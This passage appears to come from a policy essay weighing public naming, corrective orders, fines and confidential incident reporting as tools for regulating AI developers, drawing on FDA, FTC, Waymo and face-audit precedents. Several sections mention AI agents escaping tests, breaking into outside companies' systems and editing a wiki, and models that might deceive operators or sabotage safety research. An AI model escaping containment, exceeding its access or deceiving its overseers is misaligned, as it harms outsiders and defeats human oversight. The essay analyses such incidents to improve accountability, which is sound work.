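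The FDA has shown little willingness to carry out the threat. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The agency's tracking page listed no fines for missing results in the previous five years, RAPS reported.

The letters also did little to improve reporting by other sponsors. In 2021, Ramachandran and colleagues cited an estimate that more than 30% of covered trials had posted no results. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers after finding that the figure was 29.6%, according to an FDA press release. The two estimates may use different methods, but they suggest little improvement across the industry. The pre-notices seem to have corrected, and perhaps deterred, the sponsors that received them, without deterring many others.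 A sponsor that had not received one could reasonably expect the FDA to leave it alone.

The agency began publishing the pre-notices on December 4, 2023, after a campaign group petitioned it to do so. In its reply, the FDA (2024) said the letters were already very effective and that publication "may further increase" compliance. Comparing response times before and after that date would be a rare direct test of what naming adds to a request for correction. The comparison would have to account for how little room there was for improvement, since private letters already worked more than 90% of the time.

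These findings apply most directly to simple duties. A sponsor that hasn't posted its trial results can usually correct the violation by submitting data it already has, just as an AI developer could file an overdue incident report. Repairing a model that attacks outside systems is far harder. Posting one set of results also doesn't prove that the sponsor will post the next on time. The FDA said in 2024 that it was considering addressing this problem by alerting an institution's leaders when several of its trials had overdue results, so that they could correct the underlying process.

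### A drugmaker under a consent decree

The FDA makes its strongest demands through the courts. The Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy received warning letters about its factories in 2006 and 2008. In January 2012 it agreed to a consent decree that kept drugs from several factories out of the United States until outside experts and the FDA had confirmed that the factories were fixed. In May 2013 it pleaded guilty to felony charges and agreed to pay $500 million.

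Eight months later, inspectors at a different Ranbaxy factory, in Toansa, found that staff had retested ingredients that failed quality checks until they got acceptable results. The decree and the payment had not prevented a closely related failure elsewhere in the company. But the decree let the FDA extend its restrictions to Toansa within days, without another lawsuit. An AI authority would need a similar power over a developer's other models and teams.

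### Facebook and Twitter

The FTC's orders against technology companies are the closest precedents for a binding order on an AI developer. In 2011 the agency alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy, including by exposing information they shared only with friends to the apps those friends used. Facebook accepted an order, final in August 2012, that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required a privacy program with outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

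According to the FTC, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy settings page four months after the order became final. The notice had warned users that their data could be shared with apps their friends used. The sharing continued, and in 2014 a personality-quiz app used it to collect data on tens of millions of people. The app's developer passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order.

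This was a repeat failure, since the original complaint had described the same flaw. The required assessments did not prevent it. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook learned about Cambridge Analytica during that period. A direct order to stop giving apps the data of users' friends would have been easier to check than an order to run a good privacy program.

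The 2019 settlement required Facebook to create a privacy committee on its board and its chief executive to personally certify compliance. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California similarly relied on an internal committee. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook, by then called Meta, of also breaking the new terms. Meta rejected the accusation.

Twitter's case is less straightforward. In 2009, hackers twice gained administrative control of its systems, and one of them posted from Barack Obama's account. The FTC's 2011 order required Twitter to protect users' information better and not mislead them about how it did so. In 2022 the company paid $150 million for breaking that order. From 2013 to 2019 it had collected phone numbers and email addresses from more than 140 million users for security purposes and then used them to target advertising.

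Twitter had broken the order by misusing data for advertising, but that has little in common with weak protection against hackers, so it was not a repeat failure as defined here. A better example came in July 2020, when attackers tricked Twitter employees into giving them access to internal tools and took over dozens of prominent accounts, including Obama's again. The method was new, but intruders had once more gained control of the company's administrative tools. The FTC's 2022 case did not concern this attack, so an agency that counted only formal breaches would record the advertising violation and miss the failure that most resembled the original.

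Julie Cohen and colleagues conclude that FTC consent decrees have been "incapable of discouraging subsequent violations". Two famous cases can't support so broad a claim, because companies that complied attract little attention. But the Facebook case fits their complaint about compliance programs.

### Waymo and the school buses

The most relevant example of a repair is a recall of an AI driving system. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, began investigating after one of Waymo's robotaxis drove around a stopped school bus in Georgia. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar violations in that school year, including one while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report.

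Waymo agreed to a recall in early December but refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would sometimes stop for a bus and then set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo had finished updating the software in all the affected cars by November 17, more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

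The recall was weaker than a typical corrective order because Waymo itself chose the remedy, installed it and declared it complete. The filing mostly recorded what the company had already done. Waymo's cars could keep driving near schools without anyone outside the company confirming that they now waited for school buses.

Violations continued after the software update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update.

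This shows that the update did not eliminate the problem, though it may still have had some effect. Suppose NHTSA's count covered a school year from mid-August to late May, with about three months before the update and six months after. If the incident rate had not changed, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the update. A share of 55% would mean the rate had fallen by about 40%, while a share of 80% would mean it had doubled. Any growth in the distance that Waymo's cars drove would also have raised the later count. NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how the rate actually changed.

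Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, a later change may have worked where the November update did not. An inquiry can lead to a demand for another recall, but opening one does not mean the regulator has found that the remedy failed.

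NHTSA did at least discover that the problem had continued. School officials had kept their own count, so the agency did not have to rely on Waymo for evidence. But outsiders see few of the failures that occur inside an AI company.

### The case for penalties first

Some researchers think the choice between naming and orders matters less than whether disobedience has serious consequences for the firm. On this view, a firm ignores bad publicity if its customers do not care, and ignores an order if the regulator will only respond with another. The second problem arises at the FTC, which generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception. Julie Cohen and colleagues argue that small fines and symbolic injunctions fail to deter the offender and embolden its competitors.

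The best-known evidence comes from Shimshack and Ward's 2005 study of water pollution by US pulp and paper mills. They found that a fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and that the other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. These findings contrast with the results from British Columbia's list of polluters, perhaps because the province's fines had long been small.

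In a 2016 review of workplace safety research, Emile Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

Neither result proves that fines alone caused the improvement. An employer that OSHA fines has usually also received something close to a corrective order. Inspections often end without a penalty because the inspector found little wrong, so those workplaces have less room to improve. In the pollution study, officials may have reserved fines for cases where they had the best evidence and were most determined to follow up.

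The FDA's pre-notices are evidence against the strong version of this view, because more than 90% of sponsors complied although the agency had not fined anyone. About two-thirds of the decisions on private criticisms of auditors were also favorable, though there was no fine for failing. As in the pollution study, both cases involved a credible threat of something worse. The supplement makers that kept selling banned stimulants formally faced a similar threat, but obeying would have meant removing the ingredient that made their product sell.

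The necessary penalty therefore depends on the cost of the repair. A published letter might make an AI developer file a late report or publish a missing document, but it probably would not make the developer delay a profitable model for two months of retraining. Facebook's $5 billion fine was about 9% of its revenue in the previous year. The same share for the smallest of California's "large" developers would be $45 million, 45 times the state's maximum penalty for one violation.

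Keeping a product off the market until the repair passes also makes delay expensive. Ranbaxy's factories could not sell to Americans until the FDA was satisfied, whereas Waymo's cars stayed on the road while the company made its repairs.

### Why raw repeat rates mislead

Comparing repeat failures among firms that received an order and firms that did not can make a useful order look harmful. Suppose there are 200 factories. Half are careless, with a 60% chance of another accident within a year, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. A regulator sends orders to 80 of the careless factories and 20 of the careful ones, and each order cuts the factory's risk by a third. On average, about 33% of the factories that received orders would have another accident within the year, compared with 20% of those that did not, because most of the orders went to careless factories.

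| | Careless factories | Careful factories | Expected repeat accidents | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an order | 80, at 40% risk | 20, at 6.7% risk | 33 | 33% |
| Without an order | 20, at 60% risk | 80, at 10% risk | 20 | 20% |

The factories with orders have more repeat accidents, even though every order worked, because the regulator sent most of its orders to the factories that needed them. Real agencies do the same. Under the FDA's manual, for example, officials should consider a firm's history of serious violations before deciding whether to send it a warning letter despite its promise to correct its violations.

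Closer scrutiny makes repeat failures look more common than they are. The Inspector General's review found that FDA offices closely watched firms with past violations and were more likely to reinspect them soon. A developer under an order could likewise appear to get worse because someone had started searching its logs, which is how Anthropic found its fourth break-in.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because an order can be credited with a recovery that would have happened anyway, as restaurant grades were in Los Angeles. So neither the violations found in two-thirds of reinspections nor a factory's improvement after a warning letter can establish whether the letters work.

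Researchers can avoid these problems by studying random inspections. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces that California had randomly selected for inspection with similar workplaces it had not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the selected workplaces relative to the others. Only some of the inspections led to penalties, so the result supports inspection with the power to penalize, but it does not separate the effect of demanding correction from the effect of fines.

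There are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial, but a government could run the same secret tests on every developer's models before and after one developer received an order. If agents escaped in 5% of runs before the order, and the rate then fell to 1% for the developer that received it and 3% for its rivals, the order might account for about two percentage points of the improvement. That could be an underestimate, because the rivals may have improved partly for fear of receiving an order themselves.

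## Would being named cost an AI developer anything?

A developer has to obey a corrective order whatever its customers think. Naming works only through reputational loss, meaning what a firm loses, beyond fines and repair costs, when customers, workers, investors or partners treat it worse. Share-price studies suggest that investors punish companies for mistreating customers but hardly for harming outsiders, and the AI break-ins of 2026 mostly harmed outsiders. Critics have named AI companies many times. Some companies fixed the published fault, while others became more secretive or weakened their safety promises despite poor grades.

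### Polluters and financial firms

A company's share price usually falls when the press reports that it has broken an environmental law. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, asked whether reputation explains the fall. According to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured each company's unexpected share-price change over two days around the first press report, and compared the losses with the fines documented for 148 cases.

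The polluters' losses were about as large as their legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. If customers and partners had turned against the companies, they should have lost more than the law cost them. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent cases, share prices fell less and there was still no significant reputational loss. Average legal penalties had risen, but they had shrunk relative to the companies' market values.

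These results suggest that investors who sold polluters' shares when the EPA published the first Toxics Release Inventory may have expected fines and cleanup costs rather than angry customers.

Britain provides a cleaner test, because its financial regulators used to keep investigations secret until they had settled the fine and any compensation. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and its legal cost at the same time, and private lawsuits rarely followed. In the United States, the same news can emerge over several years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 British cases from 2001 to January 2011. They were left with 40 after dropping individuals, unlisted firms, and cases in which the news had leaked or something else might have moved the share price.

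For each firm, they used the movement of the whole market to predict the share price, and measured how far the real price departed from the prediction between the day before the announcement and the day after. They then subtracted the legal costs:

*Reputational loss = unexpected fall in the firm's value − fine − compensation*

The average reputational loss was 1.41% of the firm's value, nearly nine times the fines. It depended heavily on who the victims were.

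| Victims | Cases | Unexpected change in share price | Fine and compensation, as a share of firm value | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Outsiders | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | None detected |

At these averages, a firm worth £10 billion that had missold a product would lose £262 million in value, of which only £31 million would be fines and compensation. For a similar firm with weak controls against money laundering, no loss was detectable in the study. Its fine would probably be slightly larger, so the difference does not come from the penalties.

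Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a modest loss. The harm in those cases was also diffuse, since the victims of a bank that misreports its trades are hard to identify. By contrast, a company attacked by an AI agent can publish an account of the attack, as Hugging Face did. Still, the result fits the pollution studies and makes economic sense, because customers have a selfish reason to leave a bank that has cheated other customers but may not have one when it has harmed strangers.

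In a VoxEU article, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders, because the market won't. They also found no relationship between the size of the penalty and the reputational loss. This is mildly encouraging for American states with small AI fines, because a small fine need not mean a small reputational loss. Larger firms lost a smaller share of their value, though that finding depended on how the researchers handled outliers.

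### Whom an AI failure harms

AI failures can harm a developer's customers, as when a chatbot leaks its users' conversations or a coding agent deletes a client's files. They can also harm outsiders, as the break-ins of 2026 mainly did. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether OpenAI's models had also taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, who were even further removed from OpenAI. The catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would also mostly harm outsiders. Naming may therefore be weakest against the failures that worry legislators most.

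AI companies don't fit these categories perfectly, though. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so its models attacked one of its own suppliers, and a supplier can retaliate by offering worse terms. Customers can also learn something about a product they use from a failure that harms outsiders. A bank's weak money-laundering controls give savers little reason to think it will overcharge them, but if an agent escapes from a test and attacks an outsider, clients may worry about the agents they have bought from the same developer and installed on their own networks. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off some safeguards for the test, and some clients would accept that.

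Even a loss too small for these studies to detect could make a cheap precaution worthwhile. The hypothetical developer faces a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of being caught, so being named would have to cost it another $29 million to justify spending $3 million on monitoring. For a company worth $100 billion, that is about 0.03% of its value, which is too small a change for any share-price study to detect reliably.

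The threat of being named is less likely to motivate expensive precautions. If preventing the failure meant delaying a new model at a cost of $300 million, being named would have to cost the company about $3 billion, or 3% of its value, to make the delay worthwhile. That is a larger share than the average British firm lost, even when the victims were its own customers.

### Face-analysis companies after Gender Shades

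The best-known case of naming in AI began in February 2018, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They had tested commercial software that classifies people in photographs as male or female, and they named its sellers: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the gap in error rates between the groups each product classified worst and best.

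| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies improved a great deal in a little over a year, and by August 2018 all of them had smaller gaps than Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had left out. Naming probably contributed, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown how fast they were improving. Their overall error rates in 2018, 8.7% and 6.6%, were within the range of the named companies' rates before the audit.

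The auditors also warned the companies privately, sending them the results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press named them. IBM released a new version 66 days after that warning, and the other two took about six months. The improvement is therefore evidence for private notice followed by publicity, much like the sequence the PCAOB uses with audit firms, and not for publicity alone. The companies also had a commercial reason to make the repair, because it made their products more accurate overall. Developers have less reason to welcome a repair that makes a model slower or less useful.

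IBM's account of its repair was far too favorable. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, but it had counted only classifications its software made with at least 99% confidence. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 17%. An outside audit might expose a similar discrepancy if an AI developer announced a repair after bad publicity.

A later audit provides better evidence that naming mattered. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft and Amazon, whose classifiers critics had already audited publicly, had gaps of 0.25 and 0.5 points. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. Amazon's gap had been 31 points in the 2018 test. That test used different photographs, so Amazon's two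 results are not directly comparable, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

The same products did much worse at estimating age, a task the earlier audits had not covered. Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points between the groups they served best and worst. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. Age is also harder to judge than gender, and nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, so the gaps may have been even wider then. Still, the companies had evidently not used the criticism to find and fix similar faults across their products.

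For preventing repeat failures, this is a serious weakness, and it recalls the supplement makers that may have swapped one banned stimulant for another.

### Transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, risks and the use of their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. These scores show whether companies care about appearing near the bottom of a public list, although an unofficial score is not a publicity sanction.

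The rise in 2024 was at least partly real, because companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The researchers gathered public information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and spent months discussing the reports with them. This contact may have mattered as much as fear of a low score.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. A company could therefore have disclosed as much as before and received a lower score. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, all of which finished in the bottom half.

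But the new criteria don't account for all of the decline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its main model, Llama 4. Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Even AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used in training.

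Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had led early on but ranked last and second to last by 2025. If their early lead had earned them customers or staff, they had a reason to defend it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the full 2025 list, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publicity might bring the worst developers up to the industry's usual standard but would do little to raise that standard.

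IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the other two companies in the top three also sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may care more about transparency than consumers do. But companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored much higher, so the leaders may simply have put more effort into reporting.

### Safety grades and weakened pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has a panel of experts grade developers on safety. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic ranked first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. Of the eight companies the panel had also graded the previous winter, four received lower grades and only Meta improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh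 and received a failing grade.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangerous capabilities. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Reviewers quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

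The index did get companies to share information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading developers answered its survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Answering a survey takes a few employees some time, whereas a developer that promises to pause could lose its lead over its rivals. The FDA had a similar experience when sponsors quickly posted overdue trial results but some supplement makers kept selling banned stimulants.

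The companies' retreat does not prove that grades are useless, because they might have retreated sooner or further without the index. But it does show a problem with relying on comparisons, since several leading companies can weaken the same promise without any of them losing rank. Anthropic kept first place and its C+. A customer who wanted a leading model from a company with a firm promise to pause would have had no better option.

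### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI in 2026 of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety rules. The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February and the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, in case they deceived their operators or sabotaged safety research, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

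OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

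The second complaint concerns a new framework OpenAI published in May, in which it promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign each a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations, which would carry a maximum penalty of $3 million.

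OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cybersecurity risk "critical", the highest level. The company described the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices meet legal requirements. But the July break-in had just drawn attention to the danger of loss of control, and the older framework has no category for it, according to the Midas Project.

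If both complaints are right, OpenAI broke its published rules, received national press coverage for it and broke them again within months. That would be evidence that naming a developer does not deter it from reoffending. But no authority has ruled on either complaint, and both came from a private group that could not inspect OpenAI's records. OpenAI may also believe its reading of the rules is correct, in which case bad publicity gives it a reason to defend that reading rather than change its conduct.

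An official decision could settle this with little work. If the Attorney General or a court concluded that the framework required published tiers, an order could require OpenAI to publish them by a set date, and anyone could check whether it had. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would take more work, because an official would first have to decide how to measure autonomy.

### The November statement on Anthropic

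On November 18, 2026, critics named Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, in a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

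It is too early to tell whether the statement will harm Anthropic. Critics released it as the company was heading toward a public share offering, when investors' opinions matter more than usual. But a disappointing share price could have many other causes, such as a rival's new model or a general fall in technology shares.

The statement also condemns the company more than any particular act. By Braithwaite's reasoning, Anthropic then has less to gain from making amends, because it could restore its promise to pause and still be racing to build the technology. If a regulator criticized only the dropped promise, the company would have a clearer way to respond.

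### Japan's request to X

Japan's reputation-based AI Promotion Act had an early test in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's platform X, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. On January 16, the government announced that it had asked X to take measures and report its plan, and that it might issue guidance under the act if nothing improved (Bernama, *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026). *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (Kwaak, 2026) called this Japan's sternest warning yet and reported that the government had threatened "all possible measures".

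According to news reports from the time, the government publicly identified X while asking it for a correction, and had not yet issued even the guidance that the act provides for. Some later accounts call this the first official naming under the act, which is a stronger description than those reports support. The request is closer to an informal version of an FDA warning letter than to publishing a company's name as a sanction. The government had already approached OpenAI in 2025, asking it to improve Sora, its video generator, which was producing videos that closely resembled Japanese anime.

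X responded publicly that it takes action against "high-priority violative content", including nonconsensual sexual images. This describes a general policy rather than a repair to Grok. Several other governments were investigating X at the same time, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to Japan.

The case also illustrates the problem of harm to outsiders. People could appear in the altered photographs without using Grok or paying X, and some of the customers were creating the images. Those customers had little reason to leave over the abuse, and might have been more likely to leave if X had stopped it.

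### Reactions to the break-ins

There is little public evidence so far that any developer lost customers, staff or investment because of the break-ins, but such losses are hard to observe. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the news came out, so researchers cannot repeat the British study on them. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but they earn so much from advertising that probably only an extraordinary testing failure would measurably move their share prices.

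OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, which makes it even harder to tell from its sales whether customers lost trust in the company. Any rise in sales that autumn might have come from the new model despite a loss of trust, while a fall might have happened because customers preferred a rival's product.

Workers may be more sensitive than customers to a developer being named. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one reason for leaving to start a security company was the difficulty of defending against models that hack their way through a company's infrastructure. That decision came before the break-in, so it was a response to the danger rather than the publicity. Still, it suggests that some of the people OpenAI most needs care about how it handles such risks.

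Surveys could provide better evidence. Every few months, a regulator or researcher could ask large business customers which AI suppliers they had dropped and why, and ask engineers which job offers they had declined. Answers collected before an incident would provide a baseline. A sharp rise in customers and engineers rejecting the named developer, with no similar rise for rivals that had disclosed the same kind of failure, would be reasonable evidence of reputational loss.

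For now, the most visible consequence for OpenAI is California's lawsuit. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would eventually have led to an indictment or sanctions. As with the polluters, the law may hurt OpenAI more than the damage to its reputation does.

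## How each tool affects the reporting of incidents

The more a developer would lose from being named, the more reason it has to hide a failure that nobody else has noticed. A corrective order can also discourage reporting, because a developer that admits a failure may have to make an expensive repair. An authority can reduce both problems by keeping a developer's name confidential if it reports a failure and publishing the name if it hides one. This works only if developers that hide failures have a real chance of being caught, and the confidentiality withholds information from people who could use it.

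### A developer's choice

An incident report is a developer's own notice to an authority that a safety failure has occurred. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test but staff stop it inside the company's network, so nobody outside knows. If the developer cares only about money, it will report the escape when:

*cost of reporting < p × cost of being caught hiding it*

Suppose the probability p that the authority discovers an unreported failure is 20%, the repair costs $10 million, being named costs the developer $100 million in reputational loss, and the fine for hiding a failure is $1 million, as in California. The authority orders the repair whenever it learns of a failure, but it could follow any of three policies on naming.

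| Policy | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | What the developer does | Probability of detection needed for it to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name every developer that has a failure | $110 million | $22.2 million | Hides | Above 99% |
| Order repairs but name nobody | $10 million | $2.2 million | Hides | Above 91% |
| Keep reports confidential and name developers that hide failures | $10 million | $22.2 million | Reports | Above 9% |

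Under the first policy, a developer that reports a failure pays for the repair and loses $100 million in reputation. Hiding the failure would cost it $111 million if caught, but the chance of that is 20%, so hiding costs only $22.2 million on average. The second policy removes the publicity, which makes reporting much cheaper, but hiding still costs less, so the developer stays silent under this policy too. Reporting costs less than hiding only under the third policy.

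Fines could replace naming if they were large enough. If p is 20% and there is no publicity, the fine for hiding a failure would have to exceed $40 million. At 50% it would have to exceed $10 million, and at 5%, $190 million. The caps on fines in California, New York and Illinois are far too low. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover exceeds $40 million for companies with turnover above about $1.3 billion, so in this example the European Commission could deter hiding without publicity if it were willing to impose fines near the maximum.

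### When the example breaks down

The example assumes that customers treat a named developer equally badly whether it reported the failure or hid it. They may be more forgiving of honesty, as they seem to have been when Campbell recalled its soup in 1971. But if the authority named everyone, customers would have to be much more forgiving for the developer to report. Being named after reporting would have to cost it less than $12.2 million, about an eighth of what it would lose if caught hiding the failure.

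The cost of the repair matters more. With the other figures unchanged, confidentiality makes reporting worthwhile for the developer only if the repair costs less than about $25 million. If the authority might keep a profitable model off the market for months, the developer would do better to stay silent and risk discovery. A tough corrective order can therefore discourage reporting even if it stays confidential.

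Lawsuits have a similar effect. Suppose the failure harmed another company, which would win $20 million if it learned who was responsible. If reporting led the victim to find out, it would cost the developer $30 million, while hiding the failure would cost $26.2 million on average. The developer would therefore hide the failure despite the authority's promise of confidentiality.

The example also assumes that the developer knows about the failure, but OpenAI took months to find its agents' edits on the German wiki. A developer that fears what it might have to report can search its logs less carefully, and a rule that applies only to failures it has discovered would reward it for doing so.

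### The economics of confession

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model this choice for lawbreaking in general. People in the model confess only if the penalty for confessing is no more than the penalty they would face if caught, multiplied by the probability of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best penalty for confessing is equal to this product, because a lower one would encourage confession just as well but do less to deter the original offense.

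Confidentiality can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent failures. Suppose the developer could spend $2 million on a precaution that removes a 10% chance of the escape. If the authority names everyone and the developer plans to hide any failure, each failure costs it $22.2 million on average. The precaution then saves it $2.22 million, so it is worth buying. If the authority gives honest developers confidentiality, a failure costs only the $10 million repair. The precaution then saves $1 million, so the developer does without it.

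Following Kaplow and Shavell, the authority could restore the incentive to prevent failures by charging developers up to $12.2 million, on top of the repair, when they report one. They would still report, and a failure would cost them as much as before. American states would need new laws to do this. SB 53, for example, does not penalize the failure itself.

Kaplow and Shavell also argue that an offender who confesses should get a large reduction in punishment when the police have little evidence, and a small one when they have plenty. An AI authority should likewise promise confidentiality only to developers that report an incident before a victim, an employee or an inspector does. Otherwise a developer could wait to see whether anyone noticed the incident before deciding to report it.

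*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) describes another benefit of self-reporting, which is relevant to repeat failures. In its model, firms that hide violations clean up only if the government catches them, while firms that report always clean up when it is worthwhile. If ten developers hid failures like the one in the example, the authority would on average catch two and order two repairs, but it could order ten if all of them reported.

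Developers often repair failures on their own, without telling anyone, because they don't want their systems to fail again. OpenAI made such a repair in early July 2026, but it held for only about a day. An incident report would have given someone outside the company a chance to question the repair.

### Pilots and airlines

Aviation has the best-known system of confidential reporting. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

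The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a confidential reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA because it could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns.

The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. This resembles the third policy in the example, except that the FAA waives the penalty instead of the publicity.

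*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer information. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. For AI, a technical body without enforcement powers could collect confidential reports of minor failures and near misses, and a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious incidents and order repairs.

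Incident reporting systems are hard to evaluate because nobody can count the incidents that people never report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. But pilots have little reason to hide these collisions, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often people report embarrassing mistakes.

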